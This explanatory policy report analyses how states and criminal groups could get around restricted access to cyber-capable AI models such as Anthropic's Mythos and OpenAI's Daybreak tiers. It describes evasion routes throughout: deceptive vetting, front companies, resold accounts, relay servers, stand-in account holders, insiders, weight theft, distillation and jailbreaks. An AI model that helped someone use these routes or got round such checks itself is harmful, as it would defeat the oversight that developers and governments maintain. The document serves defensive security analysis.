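# How well-resourced adversaries could get around restricted access to AI models

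## What is an access-gated AI model, and who is let in?

An access-gated AI model, or restricted model, is one that its developer offers only to users or organisations it has approved. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted some of their strongest models in this way, mainly because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release looked dangerous. Companies that run power grids, hospitals or widely used software can apply for access, in the hope that they will repair their systems before attackers have equally strong tools. A state intelligence service or a large criminal group has the money, skilled staff and patience to try other ways to get the same capabilities. It might lie about its purpose to win approval, break into an approved organisation, recruit an employee, copy the model outright, take the flaws the model has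 found, or wait for a freely downloadable model to catch up.

### Models, weights and APIs

The models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code. Each model contains a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the output becomes useful. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone who has those files and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove restraints the developer built in.

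The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights to itself. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers, or to those of a cloud company such as Amazon, and receive answers. Every request includes a credential (a password, key or token) that shows the sender is authorised. The developer can therefore see which account sent a request, block some requests, keep records and cut a customer off. These controls don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone may download, run and modify its weights, and nobody can recall them after their release.

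Gating therefore requires a closed model, and it adds a vetting step to ordinary closed access. Before letting anyone in, the developer checks who the applicant is, what it wants the model for and how well it guards its own systems.

### Why one skill serves attack and defence

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A security team has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and often has to show that an exploit would work before anyone treats the repair as urgent. Attackers also find flaws and develop exploits, but they don't make the repair. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

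OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They found two previously unknown flaws that together allowed an escape from one of the browser's protective layers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. A criminal group looking for the same flaws would have done the same work up to the point of reporting them, and its requests to the model might have looked the same. Developers who want to help only defenders therefore ask who the user is as well as what the user wants.

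### Promote, manage or deny

Differential access means shaping who may use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A developer can take three broad approaches to this.

*Promoting access* means getting the capability to as many defenders as possible by publishing the weights, running early-access schemes or helping to pay for adoption. This suits capabilities that add little to what attackers can already do. *Managing access* means admitting a controlled set of users. The developer verifies their identities, much as banks must, and grants different permissions to different groups. This can still reach many defenders, but it is laborious to run and may need technical controls that do not yet exist. *Denying by default* means excluding everyone except a few chosen defenders, who are closely vetted and continuously monitored. It is meant for capabilities that would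 give their user something like the offensive reach of a state. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would have the model.

Who gets access depends on the defender as well as on how dangerous the model is. A company whose code runs inside thousands of hospitals has a stronger claim than a corner shop, because one repair protects many others and because it is more likely to have staff who can keep a dangerous tool safe. Strict limits also carry a risk, because if attackers obtain a similar capability elsewhere, the organisations that the developer turned away will face it without having had the chance to prepare. So even strict limits are meant to let some defenders in early.

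### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began near the strict end of the range. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), but declined to release it to the public. Access came through Project Glasswing, a partnership for securing important software. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, describes an invitation-only programme of 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. This is consistent with the roughly 50 initial partners reported in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40, probably leaving out the founders. Despite the small number of partners, unauthorised users gained access to the model that same month.

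On 2 June Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware firms, which the initial group had mostly lacked. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were companies or nonprofits that supply code a great many other organisations rely on. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, a sensible condition because access could leak from any partner.

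Some 200 organisations had access, but Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Glasswing thus gave approved defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack, and Anthropic expected it to be short.

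By the June announcement, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) states that a subset of participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, of all severities, between April and July. At the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm estimated would have taken a larger team several months. Finding a flaw only helps defenders once someone repairs it, and in June Anthropic was already describing checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

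### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started two months earlier, with looser restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched the programme on 5 February and presented GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's most capable model for security work so far. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer obstacles on security tasks, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In mid-April, a week after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI added further tiers for users willing to prove that they were defenders. Those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version tuned for security work. Axios wrote at the time that Anthropic thought its model too dangerous to spread widely, while OpenAI was answering similar risks by spreading its tools among people it had checked. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*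 (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

According to OpenAI's help pages, the programme is now called Daybreak Access and has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, since 10 August. A developer can restrict a model with filters that screen requests on security topics, which also block a good deal of legitimate work, and by training the model itself to refuse certain requests. Daybreak Blue removes the filters but keeps the trained refusals, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

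OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test of requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

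In August, at least, the advantage of OpenAI's gated model came more from refusing fewer requests than from greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored below it on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

Daybreak accepts individuals and organisations, provided their work is authorised. OpenAI relies on identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on permitted use and legal attestations, which are users' formal declarations that the stated facts are true. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough.

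### One model, two versions

Anthropic made a release pattern out of the split between willingness and skill. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that the two share one base model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against hacking and against questions on sensitive biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to users who already had Mythos Preview. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out, less than three months had passed since Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class. (A US export control directive then suspended access to both models for a time.)

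Gated access appeals to developers because they no longer have to choose between withholding an entire model over one dangerous skill and giving that skill to everyone. The gate protects a set of permissions more than a separate piece of technology. The restrictions also hinder honest programmers, since Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms.

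Customers can also benefit from the restricted model without interacting with it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Enterprise customers can therefore use Claude Security, a scanning service, to run Mythos on code they own. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic has been working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle.

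### Who can get in as of December 2026

On 6 October Anthropic considerably widened access to its restricted models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company merged Project Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted defenders looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) linked the expansion to Glasswing's results, which by then amounted to more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.2. TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates that model to 9 November and describes it as the restricted counterpart of the public Fable 5.2, at the same price. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*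 (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
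| Security controls | A second proof at login; new API keys at least weekly | Login that resists phishing, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model and may get an answer within two days. In April, the same model line was open to about 50 organisations. The expansion is limited, because the access tier determines which safeguards are removed, and exploit development requires the Red Team Access tier. For that tier, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant does this work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller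 firm can instead show its trading history, certified staff and recent client work.

Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have the security controls in place. Its own systems enforce a few of them directly. For example, a customer's workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the rules. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived keys.

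Approval covers a single organisation, not its sister organisations. An organisation needs separate approval to serve outside clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept products in which a client could prompt the model. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

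Government users have a separate access route. According to Anthropic, verified security teams in the US public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 since 30 November through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government work. This includes use on material covered by US arms-export rules.

OpenAI, by contrast, restricted access to its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, when it came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as finding and validating exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because it could be misused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) says that a select group within the Daybreak Red tier got access first,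 with the rest of the tier to follow.

The caution reflects a jump in the model's hacking ability, which OpenAI rates as Critical on its own risk scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same set-up. The two companies have partly swapped approaches since the spring. Anthropic began with a short list of partners and now takes applications from individuals for its strongest security model, while OpenAI, which began with broad verification, launched its strongest to a small group it selected.

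Getting approved for access is a different problem from jailbreaking a model, which means tricking it into answering a request it should refuse. Jailbreaking Fable 5.2 requires no approval, but the adversary has to get past the safeguards each time. An adversary who controls an approved account can use a model on which the developer has already relaxed many safeguards, and can ask it questions as an ordinary customer would. Restricted access depends on keeping adversaries from controlling approved accounts, so the ways around it start with the approval process and the people and organisations that have been approved.

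## Which adversaries matter, and what would they need to obtain?

Whether an adversary can get around restricted access depends on how much it can spend and what it needs. A bribed employee at an approved organisation could share a login, while copying the weights usually requires access to the developer's servers. Some adversaries may not need the model at all, because a list of the flaws it has found would be just as useful to them.

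### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), grades attackers' operations on a scale from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. The scale draws on documented attacks and on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. Each grade applies to an operation, so the same intelligence service may run a routine OC4 operation against one target and a top-priority OC5 operation against another.

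RAND also asked the experts how likely an attacker at each level was to succeed with each of 38 methods. The last column below gives examples of methods whose estimated chance of success first passes 60% at that level.

| Level | Size of the operation | Who runs such operations | Methods that first pass 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | None |
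| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Deceiving staff; attacking software that the target has not updated |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Exposed credentials; bribery and extortion; compromised suppliers; previously unknown flaws |
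| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Wiretaps; devices kept outside the office; poorly protected copies of sensitive data |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The most capable states, for their highest priorities | Planted job candidates; leverage over a whole organisation; vendors that hold sensitive information |

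The well-resourced adversaries are those at OC3 and above. A large criminal group at OC3 can plausibly afford to steal a login, bribe an employee or break in through a supplier. Getting its own person hired is much harder. RAND put the chance of that at no more than 20% for OC3, 40–60% for OC4 and over 80% for OC5, so infiltration is mostly a route for states. States can easily pay for it. RAND cites a 2015 allegation that North Korea spent $400–800 million on cyber operations, and a $10 million operation would take only 1–3% of such a budget.

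These scores are a rough guide, because each one describes a single attempt to get closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic security. Approved organisations should be harder targets, because the developers set security requirements for them, but there are many of them and the adversary may need to get into only one. If each attempt succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if *p* were 5% (an invented figure), an adversary that tried fifty organisations would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one.

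The experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, and their views on human sources and suppliers varied widely, so the scores are least certain for the attackers and routes that matter most here. The scores are also dated, because models like Mythos now find previously unknown flaws in large numbers. In 2024, RAND gave an OC2 attacker a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, but a lone professional with such a model might now manage what used to take a skilled team.

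Weaker attackers still matter where defenders are careless. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to the theft of know-how and consulted 20 experts. The experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including exploiting exposed credentials, badly configured systems and former employees. Across all levels, they worried most about human sources, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation.

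### Use, a copy, findings or a substitute

An adversary could obtain four different things, and the developer has much more control over some of them than over others.

| What the adversary obtains | What it then has | Can the developer see it or end it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Answers from the developer's model, with the permissions of an approved account | Both, if it recognises the misuse | Until someone closes the account or replaces the credential |
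| A copy of the model | The weights, which it can run and retrain on its own computers | Neither, once the files have left | Indefinitely, though newer models overtake it |
| The model's findings | Details of software flaws, perhaps with working exploits | Neither, but the software's maker can issue a repair | Until the target installs the repair |
| A substitute | A different model with similar abilities | Neither, although it may detect distillation while it is going on | Indefinitely, and its owner can improve it |

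The developer is in the strongest position when an adversary can only *use* a model, because the developer can still monitor requests and cut off the account. Two events in 2026 showed how completely a developer can withdraw access. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US directive in June covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid complications in complying. Defense One (2026) relayed an official's account that US National Security Agency red teams, which test defences by attacking them, also lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

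However, a developer can cut off a known customer more easily than it can stop an adversary who controls an approved account. The adversary's requests come from a trusted account and may look much like the owner's everyday security work. The developer has to distinguish the two before it can end the misuse.

An adversary with *a copy* no longer depends on the developer. According to RAND, whoever holds the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its basic structure), which they might work out from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Prices have changed since, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. The copy loses value as better models appear, unless its holder can improve it.

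*Findings*, meaning records of flaws already discovered, are easy to overlook. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt list weight theft, distillation and unauthorised access as ways for foreign or criminal actors to gain these capabilities. They leave out findings, although they later ask the government to help protect data on flaws discovered in federal networks. Yet an adversary that wants to enter a particular network may need only one unrepaired flaw in its software. Knowing that flaw does not help the adversary find others. The flaw also loses its value once the target installs a repair, but that can take a long time. The National Security Agency used one exploit, EternalBlue, for about five years before it became public in 2017. Even then, a repair does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

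*A substitute* can be an open-weight model, a model distilled from the restricted one, or one that the adversary builds itself. The cost varies widely. Even an OC1 attacker can wait for an open-weight model, but building a comparable model takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. Stolen know-how can help with building one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast it with stolen weights, which can be used immediately. A better training method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone able to train them. The method stays useful for weeks to years, depending on how soon others discover it or a better one.

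An adversary can use some of these things to obtain others. With access to the model, it can collect findings for itself or gather answers for distillation. With the right finding, it might break into an approved organisation and take over an account there. A stolen login can be a serious loss even if the developer closes the account within a day, because the developer can't recall the answers the adversary has already received.

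### RUSI's taxonomy of risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, classify the security risks that arise when a developer lets outsiders work with a closed model. The study, which RUSI published in May with support from Google, concerns evaluators, the outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It draws mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual specialists. In all, 39 experts contributed, from AI companies, evaluation groups, civil society, government and cybersecurity. They arrived at seven categories of risk:

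- *Model theft*: an adversary acquires a working copy, either by taking the weights or through distillation. As an example, the study cites OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models.
- *Capability reconstruction*: an adversary learns enough about how a developer made a model to build a similar one. US prosecutors, for instance, accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI data centres.
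- *Model manipulation*: an adversary changes the model itself, perhaps by corrupting its training data or removing its safety controls. The change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: an adversary tricks the model into ignoring its restraints but leaves the model unchanged.
- *Credential compromise*: an adversary gets hold of an approved outsider's credentials. In 2025, thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to take data from those companies.
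- *Access persistence*: an outsider's access outlives the period of authorisation, and an adversary exploits it.
- *Accidental exposure*: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake or protects it badly. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate controls, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

The study treats *weaponisation*, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, as a possible result of any of these. It also singles out credential compromise and access persistence because they make every kind of access more dangerous.

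RUSI's categories describe how security fails, so they don't correspond one-to-one with the four things an adversary can obtain. Credential compromise usually gives an adversary use of the model, while capability reconstruction gives it a substitute. Model theft covers both copying weights and distillation, which are better kept apart here. A distiller has to send many requests to the developer's model, which the developer may notice, and ends up with a different model that has only some of the original's abilities. Stolen findings have no category of their own, probably because the study is about people who test the model, whereas Glasswing partners use it to test other software.

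The study also distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access (AL1), an outsider can send the model requests and read its answers, but learns little about how it works. *Grey-box* access (AL2) adds partial information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may let the outsider retrain the model on new data. *White-box* access (AL3) lets the outsider inspect everything, including the weights, architecture and training data.

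An ordinary member of Project Glasswing or Daybreak Access has something close to black-box access, with some safeguards lifted. A breach of that member could give an adversary use of the model, its findings and perhaps material for distillation, but not the model's weights, because the member doesn't have them. An evaluator with white-box access may have the weights, so developers should consider how much access each outsider gets as well as how many outsiders they admit.

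Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and risk as low, medium or high. By these ratings, permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, and the ability to send requests is among the least dangerous. Sending requests is rated high for jailbreaks but only medium for model theft and weaponisation. The last two ratings may be too low for a restricted security model, whose approved users need jailbreaks less.

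The study calls some of the threats hypothetical and its severity ratings merely indicative. Each rating reflects how much a kind of access contributes to a threat, not how often the threat occurs. Some of the real-world examples also don't closely match the threats they are meant to illustrate. For model manipulation, the study cites WormGPT, a criminal tool whose maker retrained a freely available model and so needed no access to a closed one. For access persistence, it cites a contractor to Anthropic that left a folder of working documents open to the public, though there is no evidence that anyone misused them. The taxonomy works well as a checklist of what to protect, but it can't show which failure is most likely.

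### Why a state might prefer a quiet route

A criminal group that wants a ransom can act as soon as it has a working exploit. An intelligence service often gains more by staying hidden. It loses its access to a restricted model when the developer notices, and stolen findings lose value faster if their owner learns of the theft and speeds up repairs. Discovery can also expose the method of entry, which the service may have hoped to use elsewhere. RAND notes that states maintain such methods and use them repeatedly. An exploit for a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a service that already has one pays far less for the next operation, so it has good reason not to waste the exploit on an attack that is likely to be detected. Trying fifty approved organisations in turn would improve the odds of getting into one, but any of their security teams could notice and raise the alarm.

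According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check the experts' claim because the cases are secret. If it is even roughly right, the known incidents overrepresent careless intruders, and a lack of reported state break-ins at approved organisations would be only weak evidence that none had happened.

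An OC4 operation on RAND's scale can take a year and an OC5 operation several years. If other developers catch up within a year, as Anthropic expected, a campaign that started from nothing might succeed only after the restricted model had lost most of its advantage. A slow, covert campaign makes more sense for a state that is already inside an approved organisation's network, or that has recruited someone there who will get access to each new model as it comes out. A state in neither position might do better to try to obtain findings or wait for a substitute.

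How attackers will adapt to restricted access is an open research question. They might invest in their own AI tools, hack the defenders the developer has chosen, or do something else. Researchers could use game theory to compare these responses, but they would need to know the resources each response requires and what different attackers want. Detailed public threat models with this information are still scarce. The choice of defenders may also affect how attackers respond. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that limiting a powerful model to selected defenders creates a high-value target, whose security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation. If many attackers target the partners, each new member of a programme like Glasswing will give them another possible way in, as well as adding a defender.

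## Could an adversary pass the vetting or pressure an approved member?

An adversary doesn't have to break into anything if it can win approval or compel an approved organisation to cooperate. Deception is easier when a developer can find out little about an applicant, and coercion depends on which governments have power over the members. There is little public evidence about how either applies to restricted models. The best evidence comes from two related cases, the resale of ordinary AI accounts and a Microsoft programme that has shared details of software flaws with vetted companies since 2008.

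### What the checks can establish

A developer wants to know whether a capability will stay with a defender, but it can only ask for evidence that settles narrower questions.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A person with this name exists and is probably the applicant | Who pays that person, and who will use the account later |
| Company records | The company exists and has the listed owners | Who controls it behind the listed owners, and who will own it next year |
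| Past security work | The applicant has the skills and does this kind of work | Whether it also works for an attacker |
| Signed attestation | Someone has taken responsibility for a statement | Whether the statement is true, and whether it stays true |

Ownership is hard to check even when nobody lies. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from countries where it doesn't offer its models, such as China, kept using them through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese companies use a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get round controls and acquire US technology. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any that companies based in such regions own more than 50% of,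 directly or indirectly.

The rule works against a subsidiary that openly names its parent, but is much less effective against a front company, which exists mainly to hide who is behind it. Ownership stakes far below 50% can also matter for security. Qi An Xin, a leading Chinese security company, was the second-largest shareholder in the hacking contractor i-Soon with a stake of only 13%, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Hacking Headache* (2025).

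Owners also change after approval. H3C, a Chinese member of Microsoft's programme, began as a joint venture between Huawei and the American company 3Com, and now belongs to Tsinghua Unigroup and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. China Mobile has taken control of Venustech, another member. A developer can make approvals expire and require members to report a sale, but it must then trust them to be truthful or keep checking company registers itself.

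Checks on purpose have a different weakness, because good attackers and good defenders have similar CVs. Security companies in many countries hire former hackers for their skills. NSFOCUS, also a member of Microsoft's programme, was founded by members of China's first "patriotic" hacking group and has a large international business. Mei Danowski, who researches the Chinese security industry, told The Wire China that it was reasonable for Microsoft to choose such companies if they weren't on a sanctions list. Microsoft removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo360 in 2020, after the US government imposed export controls on them. Lists like these only help against companies that a government has already identified, and a competent intelligence service would apply through one that it hasn't.

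### False identities and resold accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but there is a busy trade in access to it. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell account tokens to users inside the country. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business. Other services run relay servers, which pass on a user's requests and hide where they came from. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gives both the count in its title and one of just over 10,800, so the size of the relay business is uncertain.

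Passport checks have made the trade harder but haven't ended it. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that sellers now offer synthetic documents and stand-ins, people who hold an account on someone else's behalf. Better document checks can catch forgeries but not stand-ins, because a stand-in is a real person with a real passport who falsely implies that they will be the one using the account.

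All of this concerns models on general sale, and most of the buyers probably just want a good assistant, though some may be collecting answers for distillation. An approved security account would be harder to resell because there are fewer of them, the developer usually retains the data, and OpenAI requires a physical key at login. But a state would need only one or two such accounts and could pay far more than an ordinary customer. The resale market shows that an identity check alone is weak protection once the person who passed it is willing to sell, though it doesn't show that anyone has bought access to a restricted model.

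Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, considers the resale illegal and argues that the US government has the tools to pursue the sellers. In June 2026, the government instead restricted the supply with an export control directive on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, reports that officials acted because they had learned that users could jailbreak the models and because they worried about use by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere.

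The directive excluded people by nationality, which is easy to check but a poor guide to whom someone works for. A Chinese intelligence service could recruit an American, and many foreign employees work only for their employer. Two weeks later, after progress on safeguards and on preventing diversion (technology reaching people who aren't supposed to have it), the Commerce Department restored access for selected trusted partners and their foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions expected to regain access. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, noted that the administration had not publicly explained how it chose them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had looked into their ownership.

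*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that early testers such as Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. An emergency cut-off can evidently exclude a public cybersecurity agency and leave other users connected, for reasons unrelated to how much anyone trusts them.

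### Thousands of individuals or a few large firms

In April 2026 OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, on the grounds that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This approach is fairer to small security firms without contacts at OpenAI, but it also gives an adversary a known standard to prepare for and lets it try again with each plausible applicant it can find. If the checks stopped 99% of false applications (an invented figure), a hundred independent ones would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, OpenAI might notice a batch of similar applications.

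Large firms are much harder to fake. A major software supplier has customers, regulators and years of public accounts, and no intelligence service would invent all that just to get access to a model. But when a developer approves a large firm, it mostly vets the institution and relies on the firm to choose and supervise the people who use the model. The developer therefore learns less about a typical user at a bank than about a lone researcher. Large firms also have foreign offices, outside investors and subsidiaries, any of which may give a government some influence over them.

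Limiting access to a few large organisations keeps out most impostors but does little to protect genuine members from pressure. Admitting many individuals raises the risk of impostors, which is tolerable if members who pass only a light check get modest permissions. Anthropic follows this logic by opening its lowest tier to individuals and reserving exploit development for organisations.

### When an honest member must answer to its government

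An approved organisation can be truthful about its owners and purpose and still have to hand over what it learns. The best-documented example is a Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand* that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and they may publish details before a repair exists only if they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner. The ministry therefore tends to learn about a flaw while attackers can still use it.

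The ministry then has to share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a known contractor to the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system may also help defenders, since security companies that see the reports could detect attacks sooner. They couldn't confirm how many companies see the reports.

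The Ministry of State Security also runs a vulnerability database, and 151 companies had signed up as technical partners by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They reasonably infer that the ministry almost certainly assesses these flaws for use in attacks. A 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new regulation a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

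The government can also punish a company for doing what security researchers elsewhere consider good practice. In late November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, and told the foundation that maintains it. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months about a month later, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry directly and promptly. Anthropic gives this kind of legal pressure as the main reason for its ownership rule. It argues that companies under such control find it hard to resist, whatever their employees would prefer. If that is right, background checks on staff would not address this risk.

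Refusing Chinese applicants doesn't remove the problem, because the reporting duty would also cover the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. These subsidiaries may struggle to meet the two-day deadline while complying with US export rules, and can face penalties for breaking either. An American member of Project Glasswing could run into this conflict if its staff in China used the model or received its findings. Anthropic's policy of approving one organisation at a time, without its sister companies, reduces the risk if the member also keeps the findings from its own staff in China.

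### Microsoft's early-warning programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare protections for their customers. It has around 100 members. Most hear about a flaw 24 hours before Microsoft releases the fix, and a smaller vetted group may hear up to two weeks before. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and their contracts forbid them from taking part in attacks. In 2025, at least 19 members were Chinese, by The Wire China's count, and 12 of those were also technical partners of the database run by China's Ministry of State Security.

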